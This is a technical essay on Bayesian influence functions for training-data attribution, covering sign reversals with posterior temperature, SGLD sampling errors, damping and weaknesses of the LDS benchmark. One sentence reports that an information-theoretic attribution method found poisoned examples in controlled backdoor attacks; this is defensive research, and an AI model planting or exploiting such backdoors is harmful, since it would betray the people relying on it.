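The formula is correct at every temperature, but it describes the average over the posterior. Removing the first example from a large dataset and retraining a single model would slightly lower w and improve the prediction for the query. By that test the example is harmful, and the high-temperature score gives the wrong sign.

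In linear regression with several weights and arbitrary inputs, the covariance is r_q r_i k + ½k², where r_q and r_i are the residuals and k is the posterior covariance of the two predictions. If the first term is negative, the sign changes once |k| exceeds 2|r_q r_i|. The sign therefore changes at a smaller |k| for examples that the model already fits well. If the example's residual were −0.05 instead of −1, the sign would change at s² = 0.01.

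Explaining the query's prediction instead of its loss avoids the problem, at least in a linear model. Kreer and colleagues define the BIF for any function of the weights, so this needs no new theory. In the regression above, the covariance of the prediction with the example's loss is −s², which is negative at every temperature.

For classifiers, the expansion can predict a sign change that never happens. Suppose one weight w sets the log-odds between two classes, and the query and the example have opposite labels. Raising w always lowers one loss and raises the other, so their covariance is negative however wide the posterior is. But the expansion around w = 0 gives −s²/4 + s⁴/32, which is positive when s² exceeds 8. With a log-probability loss, a wide posterior is therefore not enough to turn a negative covariance positive, because some change in the weights must also raise both losses.

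### Credit for reducing uncertainty

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) deliberately gives training examples credit for narrowing predictions. It scores a set of examples by how much the uncertainty about the query's prediction, measured by entropy, would grow without them. The paper calculates this uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a standard model of uncertain functions, built from the gradients of the trained network's outputs. In regression, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process does not depend on the targets, and the paper treats classification as regression to keep the calculation simple.

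When the observations are very noisy, the score for one example is proportional to the squared covariance between the model's predictions on the example and on the query. The second-order term in linear regression, ½k², is the same kind of quantity. Because squaring removes the sign, the score shows that an example helped to settle the prediction but not in which direction.

This can be useful. Tailor and colleagues wanted to avoid crediting mislabelled examples and outliers, which classical influence functions often rank highly, and their method found the poisoned examples in controlled backdoor attacks. A BIF from a wide posterior mixes this kind of credit with the ordinary kind, in proportions that depend on the temperature. Someone tracing a harmful answer could then find refusals among the top-scoring examples, because the refusals constrain the same predictions as the examples that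 taught the model the answer.

### The lemon and the oranges

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and found that the two methods gave some training images opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. A similar reversal occurred for a sea bird, another of the four query images they show. In three of the four cases, both methods still ranked the same training image as the most influential.

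They suggest that both answers may be right at different levels of detail. Any picture of fruit may help the model recognize fruit in general, while a picture of an orange makes it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If so, their sampling settings were too coarse to detect the finer distinction. They propose testing this conjecture by varying the settings.

A made-up calculation shows how this could happen. The loss on the lemon image is the loss for recognizing a fruit plus the loss for choosing "lemon" among the fruits, and the loss on an orange image splits in the same way. Assume that the fruit part is the same for both images and varies independently of how much the model favours one fruit over the other.

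In a narrow posterior, all the sampled models give fruit a probability of 0.98 or 0.99. Half of them lean towards "lemon" and give the correct fruit 0.6 of that probability on the lemon image but 0.4 on the orange image, and the other half do the reverse. The differences in this split contribute −0.041 to the covariance and the differences in fruit probability contribute almost nothing, so the orange is harmful. In a wide posterior, half the models give fruit a probability of only 0.3, while the other half still give it 0.99. Even if the split widens to 0.7 and 0.3, the differences in fruit probability now contribute 0.356 and the differences in the split −0.179. The total is 0.177, so the orange is helpful.

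Kreer and colleagues also found few images with strongly harmful BIF scores. The lowest scores were typically about a tenth of the size of the highest, whereas with EK-FAC the two were often similar in size. A wide posterior would produce this pattern. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes of all the examples cancel, so the first-order scores of the whole training set add up to zero. The second-order terms do not cancel, and where the losses curve upwards, they all make the examples look more helpful. But Kreer and colleagues give a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, which is that an unrelated image should have a correlation close to zero.

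A difference in damping could also explain the disagreement over the oranges, since damping alone can reverse a sign. Kreer and colleagues report no EK-FAC run with damping that matches the BIF's. Testing the conjecture about coarseness would require lowering the temperature at a fixed ratio and seeing whether the oranges become harmful.

### Temperature as resolution

The idea that temperature sets a level of detail comes from work on a different quantity, the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain. If the data constrain every direction, it equals half the number of weights. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights from the same local posterior as for the BIF, averaging how far the mean loss rises above its value at w*, and multiplying that average by nβ.

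*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) examines which patterns in a text corpus affect this estimate. It uses singular value decomposition to split the probabilities of what follows each piece of text into components called modes, ordered by strength. In the Pile, a large text collection, one strong mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a following comma. Another links "in order" and "in response" with a following "to". If two expressions occur only together, the strength of their mode is the square root of their probability, so rare patterns have weak modes.

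Chen and Murfet's main theorem compares two runs of the sampler with the same random noise, one using the real distribution of text and the other a simplified distribution without the weaker modes. If the model's gradients and log-probabilities barely change between the two distributions, the two estimates of the learning coefficient stay close. The theorem allows a larger gap between the estimates as β rises, so more modes can be dropped without a visible effect when β is low than when it is high. Chen and Murfet conclude that a colder posterior (higher β) resolves finer patterns, including rarer pairs of words.

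The argument is suggestive, but the theorem only limits how much the weak modes can matter and does not prove that they show up once the posterior is cold enough. It also concerns one number for the whole model instead of the covariance between two losses. The proof requires the damping ratio to be larger than a bound on how fast the gradient can change, and this bound is at least the largest curvature in the region. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which gives a damping ratio of 30, so the bound must be below 30. They cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a much smaller image network.

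For a quadratic loss, resolution has an exact meaning. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for the estimate in which, in the notation used here, a direction with curvature λ contributes

½ λ/(λ + γ/nβ)

A direction much sharper than the damping ratio adds the full ½ to the count, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing. Lowering the temperature brings more directions into the count only if it also lowers the damping ratio. Some of what researchers call the resolution of temperature is therefore an effect of the damping ratio. The invented lemon calculation depends only on the width of the posterior, which is separate from the damping ratio.

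Ji and colleagues also looked for a natural threshold in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, and found none. As they lowered the damping ratio from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the count kept growing, roughly fourfold for each tenfold reduction. The curvatures had no gap separating the directions that matter from those that don't.

### How far the quadratic picture reaches

Ji and colleagues measured how wide the posterior can become before the loss is no longer approximately quadratic. They tested a model on completing nested brackets, moving the weights of one attention head or MLP (a block of ordinary neural-network layers) at a time and comparing the model's predictions before and after. The radius r in their experiments is the standard deviation of the prior as a fraction of the typical size of the weights, so a larger radius means weaker localization.

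For seven components at six stages of training, they sampled from the posterior with the real loss and again with its quadratic approximation, at three radii and five temperatures. The table compares the resulting estimates of the learning coefficient at an inverse temperature of 1,000:

| Radius | Real loss compared with quadratic approximation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | within 1.2% in every case |
| 0.15 | from 2.1% below to 8.6% above |
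| 0.4 | from 2.0% to 44.1% above, where the sampler passed its checks |

The largest gap was in an early MLP about 2,000 steps into training. Attention heads stayed within 10.5% even at the largest radius. At the end of training, the one MLP that passed the checks at this radius was off by 20.4%.

Finer measurements with random changes to the weights covered 33 components and all 154 saved stages of training. The median gap between the real average loss and the quadratic one was 0.16% at a radius of 0.05, 0.65% at 0.1, 2.5% at 0.2 and 9.8% at 0.4. The gap roughly quadruples each time the radius doubles, as expected if the first correction grows with the fourth power of the distance. At a radius of 0.4, only 18% of the cases had every sampled model within the region where predictions stayed nearly the same.

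Attribution can change sign even when the match at small radii is close. This happens in the regression above, although its losses are exactly quadratic, because the second-order term comes from multiplying two curved losses together. The learning coefficient is also an average over many directions and cannot be negative for a loss measured from its minimum. An attribution score can be the small remainder of large positive and negative contributions, and then a 1% error in each may reverse its sign. Changing one component at a time also does not show what happens when the sampler moves many components together, as it usually does for the BIF.

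### Abrupt changes with temperature

The expansion and the radius experiments both assume that the posterior covers one region around the trained weights and widens smoothly. But the posterior may instead move from one kind of solution to another as the temperature changes. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) studies such changes in three models: a mixture of two symmetric normal distributions, a regression with a low-rank coefficient matrix, and a neural network with more weights than it needs. In all three, the posterior variance of key quantities peaks sharply at certain temperatures, where the structure of the typical solution changes.

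Plummer uses an identity that also applies to attribution. The posterior average of any quantity changes with β at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the log-likelihood of the data. For the query's loss, this rate is the sum of the BIFs of all the training examples. If the query's average loss drops suddenly as the posterior cools, there must therefore be large BIFs at that temperature, with the helpful ones outweighing the harmful ones.

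*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* explains how such a transition can reverse the sign of a single score. Suppose the posterior has a share π of its probability in one region and 1 − π in another. The covariance of the two losses is then the average covariance within the regions plus

π(1 − π) × (difference in the average loss on i) × (difference in the average loss on q)

The second part is largest when the regions have equal shares. Suppose the covariance within each region is 0.05, and the first region's loss is 1 lower than the second's on the example and 0.5 higher on the query. With 98% of the probability in one region, the total covariance is 0.04 and the example is helpful. With equal shares, the total is −0.075 and the example is harmful. Once nearly all the probability has moved to the other region, the total returns to 0.04. The sign changes twice, even though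 the covariance within each region stays at 0.05.

Temperature can change each region's share of the posterior probability because it changes the balance between a good fit and a large volume of suitable weights. To leading order, the logarithm of a region's probability is −nβL − λ log(nβ), where L is its lowest mean loss and λ is now its learning coefficient. If one region's loss is 0.01 lower per example but its learning coefficient is 5 higher, the two regions are equally probable at an nβ of about 4,200. The simpler region is more probable at a somewhat higher temperature, and the better-fitting one at a lower temperature.

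It is unclear how often this happens with a local BIF, because Plummer's posteriors are not tied to one set of trained weights. A strong enough localization penalty excludes the second region, but a weak one may include it, and the scores then depend partly on solutions other than the trained model's.

### Sign changes during training

Influence also changes sign as a model learns. Lee and colleagues trained a small two-layer linear network to link objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine to their features. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Early in training, more weight on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, more weight on the dog raised the loss on the sparrow. The influence peaked as the network began to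 learn each new distinction.

Three methods gave similar results: the local BIF, an exact formula for the classical influence function in this network, and retraining without the dog. Lee and colleagues also found sign changes and peaks in Pythia language models. Some of these occurred at known steps in the models' development, such as the formation of the circuit that continues repeated sequences.

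The number of examples n and the inverse temperature β enter the posterior only as a product, so cooling the posterior resembles adding data. If models learn broad categories before finer ones, a dog example might help with a sparrow at high temperature, as it would early in training, and hurt at low temperature, as it would later.

The experiment does not establish that changing the temperature can reverse an example's influence, because Lee and colleagues varied the training time and kept the sampler's settings fixed. The classical influence function, which has no temperature, also changed sign, so the reversal does not need a wide posterior. The different slopes of the losses at early and late weights can be enough to cause it. Raising the temperature around a finished model adds random variation around the late weights rather than restoring the early ones. This variation may damage fine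 distinctions before broad ones, or both together. Raising β also differs from raising n, because it gives the same examples more weight instead of adding new ones.

Testing the parallel on the small network would take little compute. One could use only the finished model, hold the damping ratio fixed and raise the temperature in steps. If the dog became helpful to the sparrow again, raising the temperature would have reproduced the early stage of learning without changing the trained weights.

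## Does the sampler draw from the distribution that the settings describe?

The sampler does not always draw from the distribution that the settings describe. A chain that is too short does not reach its intended spread along flat directions, and noise from small batches adds spread along sharp ones. Both errors resemble a higher damping ratio, so an analyst can mistake them for real effects of temperature or localization.

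### The SGLD update

As a formula, each SGLD step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[(nβ/m) Σ_{k in batch} ∇ℓ_k(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε ξ_t

Here ε is the step size, m is the batch size, and ξ_t contains a fresh standard normal number for each weight. The square brackets contain the scaled batch gradient and the pull towards w*. A draw is one recorded state of the chain. Burn-in is the early part of the chain, which the analyst discards because it is still close to the starting point.

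β and γ define the local posterior, but ε, m, the number of chains, the number of draws and the burn-in do not. In the ideal case of tiny steps and endless chains, these five settings would have no effect on the scores.

### Short chains and flat directions

Along a flat direction the loss has no gradient, so only the pull and the noise act. Each step multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − εγ/2 and adds noise with variance ε. For small εγ, the variance after t steps is

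(1/γ)(1 − exp(−εγt))

The final value, 1/γ, is the variance of the local posterior. In Kreer and colleagues' speed comparison on language models, ε was 5×10⁻⁶, γ was 300 and each chain had 500 draws, so εγt is 0.75 and the variance reaches only 53% of its final value. In their CIFAR-10 run, with ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 10,000 and 100 draws, εγt is 10 and the variance reaches nearly 100%.

Neither run had a burn-in, so the results include the early draws. Averaged over all draws, the variance is about 30% of its final value in the speed comparison and 90% in the CIFAR-10 run. A settled chain would need a γ of about 1,000 to match the speed comparison's average variance. In flat directions, the speed comparison therefore had an effective damping ratio of about 34 instead of the nominal 10.

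In such a short chain, the number of steps limits the spread as much as γ does. Lowering γ from 300 to 30 should make the variance ten times as large, but after 500 steps it would be only 37% larger. A sweep over γ would then give the false impression that localization hardly matters. Directions with curvature λ settle faster than flat ones, because nβλ + γ replaces γ in the exponent. Unfinished chains therefore mainly understate the influence of examples that act through flat directions, such as example B in the two-weight model.

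Successive draws also resemble each other. In the CIFAR-10 run, a displacement along a flat direction takes about 20 steps to shrink to a third of its size, so the 400 draws from four chains are equivalent to only 10 to 20 independent draws along that direction. If two losses vary mainly along flat directions, that is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 between them from zero.

Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B. They ran chains of 160 steps on four attention heads, one MLP and the full model, at four stages of training, with γ = 100. The weights typically ended about 3.0 times their own size away from where they started at a step size of 10⁻⁵, and 6.9 times at 10⁻⁴. The formula above predicts the ratio between these distances, 2.3. Raising nβ from 636 to 1,700 left both distances unchanged, so the step size determined the spread and the temperature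 had no visible effect.

None of these chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. According to the formula, the chains in the speed comparison, which used models from the same Pythia family, would end with a spread of 0.042 per weight, close to the 0.038 in Ji and colleagues' runs with the smaller step. To keep the weights from moving more than a twentieth of their size, γ would have to be about 700,000. Ji and colleagues found that at that strength the loss gradient becomes negligible and the chain samples only the Gaussian around w*.

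### Small batches heat the chain

The gradient of a random batch differs from the full gradient by chance, and this error acts as extra noise. Let σ² be the variance of the per-example gradients along some direction. The scaled batch gradient then has variance (nβ)²σ²/m. The update multiplies it by ε/2, which gives a variance of ε²(nβ)²σ²/(4m) per step. Relative to the injected noise, which has variance ε, this is

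ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m)

A value of 0.1 makes the chain about 10% hotter than intended along that direction. Per-example gradients usually vary most along sharp directions, so the extra heat gives more weight to examples like A, which act through those directions.

The ratio of batch noise to injected noise grows with the square of nβ, which can distort a comparison of temperatures. Kreer and colleagues' run on single tokens from the Pile had nβ = 2,000, ε = 8×10⁻⁷ and m = 64, so the ratio is 0.0125σ². If σ² is 10 along some direction, batch noise adds 12.5% to the variance. If the analyst then raises nβ and γ tenfold to cool the posterior at a fixed damping ratio, leaving ε and m unchanged, the variance should fall to a tenth. Instead it rises by 20%, because the batch noise is now 12.5 times as strong as the injected noise. Restoring the original ratio would take batches a hundred times as large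 or steps a hundred times as small. With the smaller steps, flat directions would need ten times as many steps to settle.

Large steps cause a further error even without batch noise. They multiply the variance along a direction by 1/(1 − ε(nβλ + γ)/4), and the chain diverges once ε(nβλ + γ) exceeds 4. Cooling the posterior makes the chain diverge at a smaller step size.

### Preconditioned samplers and the benchmark

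These calculations apply to plain SGLD. Preconditioned versions give each weight its own step size. With RMSProp, the most common choice, the step is ε divided by the sum of the weight's recent typical gradient size and a small constant that prevents division by zero. The noise changes to match, so in principle preconditioning changes the sampler's speed but not its target distribution. At the settings of the speed comparison, a flat direction would settle completely if its weights had typical gradients of 0.01, but would reach only 7% of its final variance if they had typical gradients of 10. Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned versions gave better results over a wider range of settings.

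*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in succession. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so these networks have flat directions, as ordinary neural networks do. Mathematicians have derived their exact learning coefficients, so the samplers' estimates could be checked against them. The networks had between 100,000 and 100 million weights, and each chain ran for 50,000 steps, of which the first 90% were burn-in.

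The samplers were plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp, a version of SGLD modelled on the Adam optimizer, and two methods with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. Each was accurate on average at some step size. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less scatter, and ranked networks more accurately. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its chains diverged.

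The samplers also failed in different ways when the step size was too large. RMSProp produced large spikes in the loss and estimates that were far too high, whereas the Adam version got worse gradually, without an obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the learning coefficients of attention heads in a small language model, where the true values are unknown. RMSProp gave consistent curves over training and returned error values when the step was too large, but plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers.

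Hitchcock and Hoogland found a different ranking of samplers at points with fewer flat directions, which they tested on networks of up to about 10,000 weights. There the two momentum methods did best overall, while RMSProp and Adam consistently overestimated the coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain the overestimates.

A sampler can score well on this benchmark and still give poor attributions. Nearly flat directions add little to the learning coefficient, so a sampler can estimate it well without spreading out along them, but these directions can decide which training example ranks first. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD offer no guarantee either, because they assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, which is false for a deep linear network with more than one layer. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

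### Choosing settings by the loss trace

Researchers judge a chain mainly by its loss trace, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They studied two transformers, one trained on patterns of occupied sites on a lattice and the other on colliding grains, and sampled with RMSProp. For each model, they swept over step size, nβ and γ at several stages of training. In a healthy trace, the loss rises above its value at w* and then fluctuates around a stable mean. They rejected settings if the trace had large spikes, kept drifting or was strongly correlated from step to step, or if separate chains levelled off at different values. If no settings passed, they used more steps or larger batches.

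None of these criteria depends on the susceptibilities, so the team could not favour settings that gave the answer it hoped for. But the procedure chooses nβ and γ to make sampling stable, and these two settings also define the quantity being measured. Hitchcock and colleagues say that the need for stable sampling leaves few settings to choose from, and they did not systematically study how the results depend on the settings.

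A level loss trace is also little evidence that a chain has spread out along flat directions, because movement along them barely changes the loss. The lattice model's chains ran for 10,240 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁷ and a γ of 0.5, and the draws came from the last 512 steps. With plain SGLD, a flat direction would have reached 0.05% of its final variance. RMSProp could lengthen the steps at most a thousandfold, because its added constant was 0.001, and even then the variance would have reached only 40%. These chains could therefore pass every test on the loss trace without reaching the spread that γ specifies.

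A stable ranking doesn't prove that the chain has converged either. In a large set of SGLD runs on Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the loss was still rising during the last 60 draws in 90.5% of them. Using only those draws instead of the whole chain typically almost doubled the estimated learning coefficients. Yet the two sets of estimates ranked the model's components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.994.

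### Moving only the attention weights

Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights vary in most of their language-model experiments and held the others at their trained values. In the speed comparison, they also let the MLP weights vary. Sampling only the attention weights leaves fewer weights to disturb the model, but the score then estimates how the query's loss would change if an example counted more in the training loss and only the attention weights could adapt.

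To first order, the restricted score uses only the attention part of each gradient and of the Hessian. Suppose a model has one attention weight and one MLP weight, with equal curvature and no interaction between them. The query's gradient is (1, 1) and the example's is (1, −2). If only the attention weight can change, upweighting the example lowers the query's loss. If both can change, the query's loss rises, because the MLP weight has an opposite effect that is twice as large. An example that affects only the MLP weight gets a first-order score of zero from the restricted sampler, however large its effect on the model.

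Hitchcock and colleagues saw a difference of this kind in the model of colliding grains. They measured how its average loss would respond to training data with stronger collisions. When only the attention heads could vary, the response changed sign as the model learned to handle collisions, but when all the weights could vary, it stayed flat throughout training. The restricted measurement was useful for studying what the heads do, but it did not describe the whole model's response.

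This mismatch may have contributed to the local BIF's low LDS of 0.11 on Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights, but the retraining runs they used as the standard updated every weight. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Repeating the test while sampling all the weights would help separate the two explanations.

### Separating sampling failures from effects of temperature

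The simplest check is to change settings that should not affect the result. If the analyst keeps the temperature fixed and either halves the step size while doubling the number of steps or uses larger batches, the ranking of examples should stay the same apart from random error. Comparing the rankings from two separate groups of chains at the same temperature shows how large that error is. A difference between temperatures is convincing only if it is larger than this error and remains when the step size and batch size change.

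Chains that all start at w* can agree simply because none has moved far, so a better test is to start some of them at random draws from the Gaussian that the localization term defines. The randomly started chains have the right variance along flat directions from the first step, and they settle quickly along sharp directions, provided the initial displacement does not make them diverge. If the two sets of chains give different scores, the ones that started at w* are probably too short. The analyst can also measure the variance of the weights' displacement along flat directions and compare it with 1/γ.

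As another control, Ji and colleagues repeated a run with identical noise but without the loss gradient. If the attribution scores hardly change, the data are not shaping the distribution, and the ranking is close to gradient similarity. This can also happen with a perfect sampler if the damping ratio is very high, so the control shows whether the data matter but not whether the sampler is at fault.

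Plummer's identity provides a more specific test. It uses covariances to predict how the query's average loss changes with temperature, so the analyst can run chains at two nearby temperatures with the same γ and compare the observed change with the prediction. When the losses are quadratic and centred on w*, chains that are far too short show only about half the predicted change.

Ji and colleagues avoided SGLD's step-size and batch errors in small regions around w* by using a Metropolis sampler. The sampler proposes new weights by mixing the current ones with a draw from the Gaussian prior, then computes the loss on a full, fixed set of inputs. It always accepts a proposal that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises it with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. Four chains from different random starts agreed in all 288 of the distributions they sampled. The method worked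 for one component at a time, at a temperature where the posterior stays close to the prior. In a colder posterior, or with many components moving together, most proposals would raise the loss too much for the sampler to accept.

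## How much do measured attributions change with the settings?

When the local BIF is applied to a small image classifier, its score on the LDS, the standard retraining benchmark, hardly changes over a wide range of temperatures and localization strengths. For a small language model, the score depends heavily on both, and the best setting found scores only half as well as EK-FAC. However, the LDS is a weak test of the top of a ranking. In language models, attribution methods with and without the Hessian can rank the same examples very differently.

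### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Kreer and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 retraining study five times. Each time, they computed all the scores from one trained ResNet-9, then retrained the network from scratch on each of 100 random subsets of the images under study and measured the losses on 10,000 test images.

The sweep over settings limited the images under study to 4,750, a tenth of the training set. It combined four values of nβ (100 to 3,000) with five of γ (1,000 to 100,000), so the damping ratio ranged from 0.33 to 1,000. The sweep included runs with and without a burn-in of 100 steps. Some chains diverged. With the burn-in, the LDS was stable across all combinations whose loss trace settled.

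The LDS hardly changed with γ. Chains that were too short probably don't explain this, although they can make localization look unimportant. If the sweep used the same step size and number of draws as the main experiment, the variance along flat directions at the lowest γ would average 77% of its intended value after the burn-in and would still be almost 60 times as large as at the highest γ. The settings would then have produced different distributions.

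The retraining is a more likely explanation. The retrained networks saw each of their images only once, in batches of 1,024. The subsets in the sweep contained about 475 or 1,425 images, so by the reported settings each network made one or two updates on them, after a short warm-up on other images. The network that supplied the scores had trained for eight passes through the data, or about 370 updates. A stable LDS therefore means that all the settings were about equally good at predicting the effect of one or two updates on a barely trained network, but it is much weaker evidence about the finished classifier.

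Short retraining may also partly explain why every method scored higher when fewer images were studied. In a single small gradient step, the contributions of the images in the batch add together, which is the assumption behind the LDS. Kreer and colleagues suggest instead that leaving out a few images changes a small dataset proportionally more than a large one.

LDS differed widely between random seeds, more than it did between settings. The differences between seeds may partly be noise in the retrained networks, since the team trained only one network per subset. Suppose the choice of training images explains a quarter of the variance in a query's loss, and the random starting weights and data order explain the rest. Even perfect attribution scores would then reach a correlation of only 0.5 with the measured losses. Two settings are therefore best compared on the same seed and the same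 retrained networks.

### What a stable LDS can hide

Suppose that each training example enters a subset independently with the same probability, and let τ_i and τ'_i be the scores that two attribution methods give to example i. The correlation between the two methods' predictions over many subsets is then

Σ_i τ_i τ'_i / √(Σ_i τ_i² · Σ_i τ'_i²)

Every example contributes to this sum, so thousands of weak examples can outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose that ten of 10,000 training examples have a true effect of 10 on the query, and the rest have effects of +1 or −1 in equal numbers. If one method gets every effect right and another differs only in giving the ten strong examples a score of zero, the correlation between their predictions is 0.95. If noise in retraining limits the first method to an LDS of 0.50, the second still gets about 0.48, even though it misses the ten examples an investigator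 would most want to find.

Two methods with the same LDS can also disagree with each other. If retraining had no noise and both methods had an LDS of c, the correlation between their predictions could be as low as 2c² − 1. For an LDS of 0.5 this is −0.5, so the two methods could even tend to rank examples in opposite orders, though this is unlikely in practice.

The CIFAR-10 results may have a further weakness. The standard definition of LDS, given in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, computes the correlation across subsets, separately for each query. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print computes it across queries within each subset, then averages over subsets. Under that formula, a method could do well without ranking the training images, by giving them all the same score for a given query and making that score higher for queries that are harder to classify.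 If the experiments followed the printed formula, part of the stable LDS may come from stable differences in difficulty between test images.

An attribution method can have a high LDS even when its scores barely correlate with the measured effects of deleting single examples. Ma and Nyarko tested their method on a network with 110,000 weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The method's LDS was 0.49, but the correlation between its scores and the effects of deleting one example at a time was only 0.022. No other method in their comparison did better on either measure. These results don't prove whether the individual scores are right or wrong. The high LDS is not enough to show that they are right, and the low correlation may be due to the randomness of retraining, which can swamp the tiny effect of deleting one image.

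A direct test would count how many of the top ten or top hundred examples stay the same when the temperature changes, but Kreer and colleagues report only the LDS for their sweeps. They mention that, for one query to Pythia-2.8B and 400 training sequences, BIF results were more consistent across settings than EK-FAC results, but they give no overlap figures. EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when they repeated it with identical settings, probably because it estimates curvature from randomly sampled model outputs. The top sequences from both methods were hard to interpret.

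### The language-model result

For their second retraining experiment, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M for one pass on English Wikipedia text, which they had cut into 4,096 sequences. They repeated the fine-tuning on 100 random halves of this data and measured the loss on 256 other sequences:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
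| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 subsets, the standard error of each average is only about 0.01, and the BIF's deficit is too large to be chance, even though the standard deviations look large beside the differences. EK-FAC's small lead over gradient similarity is less certain. None of these figures includes the variation between runs of the sampler.

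The BIF's LDS of 0.110 is also the best result of a wide search over settings. Choosing settings by their LDS tends to inflate the reported score, so a user without retrained models to tune on should expect less than 0.110. Unlike on CIFAR-10, the score was sensitive to the settings.

Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models, and expect better samplers and settings to close it. Theory supports them, because the local BIF's definition does not by itself limit its score to 0.110. The BIF's ranking approaches that of gradient similarity at a high damping ratio, so some setting should score at least 0.198, given a narrow posterior, enough draws and all the weights free to move.

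Having too few independent draws may be part of the problem. The run kept 1,200 draws from four chains, but successive draws resemble each other along flat directions as much as in the CIFAR-10 run, so they are equivalent to only 30 to 60 independent ones. An estimated correlation between two losses therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.13 to 0.18. The CIFAR-10 run matched EK-FAC with even fewer effective draws, but a few draws may be enough to reveal the coarse structure of images from ten classes, and Wikipedia passages may lack such a structure.

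The other likely cause is that the sampler was restricted to the attention weights, which more draws would not correct. Using correlations instead of covariances probably matters less. Kreer and colleagues calculated scores from correlations between whole sequences and from covariances between tokens, and the LDS was the same.

The benchmark may favour gradient similarity. With batches of 256 sequences, fine-tuning on half of the data takes only eight updates, so the model has little time to move far along flat directions. Correcting for curvature should matter little in such a short run, which is consistent with the small gap between EK-FAC and gradient similarity. A longer run could change the order of the methods. The experiment still shows that the BIF's good result on images does not carry over to language models at the settings tried.

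### Damping in classical influence functions

Studies of damping in classical methods are also relevant to the BIF, since damping corresponds to γ/nβ to first order. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* varied damping and other settings, one or two at a time, for several classical methods, including influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities during training. The models were a small digit classifier, a ResNet-9 that separates two classes of images, and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. The experiments measured the LDS on 50 retrained models.

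Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. In one case, raising the damping from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS of an influence function that used an iterative solver. The best values also differed between models. For the digit classifier, scores computed from the model after five passes through the data did best, but the same choice did badly for the ResNet-9.

The effect of one setting can also depend on another. TRAK's developers were surprised to find that keeping more dimensions when compressing the gradients could lower the LDS. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity* traces this to overly weak damping. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did badly at low damping, but the extra dimensions helped when the damping was well chosen. Varying one setting while holding the others at their defaults can therefore make a helpful change look harmful.

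The paper also proposes a rule for choosing the damping λ without retraining. Let F be the average, over the training examples, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which serves as an estimate of curvature. For a query with gradient g_q, define

t_k = g_qᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g_q

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)

The user computes ξ for a set of queries at several values of λ and picks the λ whose average ξ is closest to 0.5.

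Damping gives each direction a factor of 1/(curvature + λ), and ξ is a weighted average of these factors divided by their root mean square. It equals 1 when the factor is the same in every direction, as in gradient similarity, and is close to 0 when a few flat directions have far larger factors than the rest. A value of 0.5 therefore means that curvature still matters but the flattest directions do not completely dominate.

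In the earlier two-weight model, ξ is 0.20 without damping, 0.50 at a damping of 0.02 and 0.96 at 0.1. The rule would set the damping to 0.02. At that value, example B, which acts through the flat direction, has more than three times the influence of example A. At the damping ratios usual for the local BIF, which are 1 and above, A would have more influence than B.

The theory behind the rule gives a condition under which more damping must raise the correlation. Computing one side of the condition requires retrained models, so the rule replaces that side with the constant 0.5. In six experiments, with models from logistic regression to a music transformer, the damping it chose did much better than no damping and was often close to the best. A simpler rule set the damping at a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of F, but no single percentile worked in all six. To first order, the ξ rule could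 also set γ/nβ for a local BIF, but the paper does not test this, and the rule would not determine the temperature itself. The rule is designed to achieve a high LDS, so it guarantees nothing about the top-ranked examples.

In Ma and Nyarko's method, a longer run of simulated gradient steps corresponds to weaker damping. Both of their accuracy measures rose steeply as runs lengthened to 200 steps, then levelled off. At a step size of 0.03, the most stable one they tried, 200 steps correspond to a damping of about 0.17, in addition to the method's explicit damping.

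### Errors in the curvature itself

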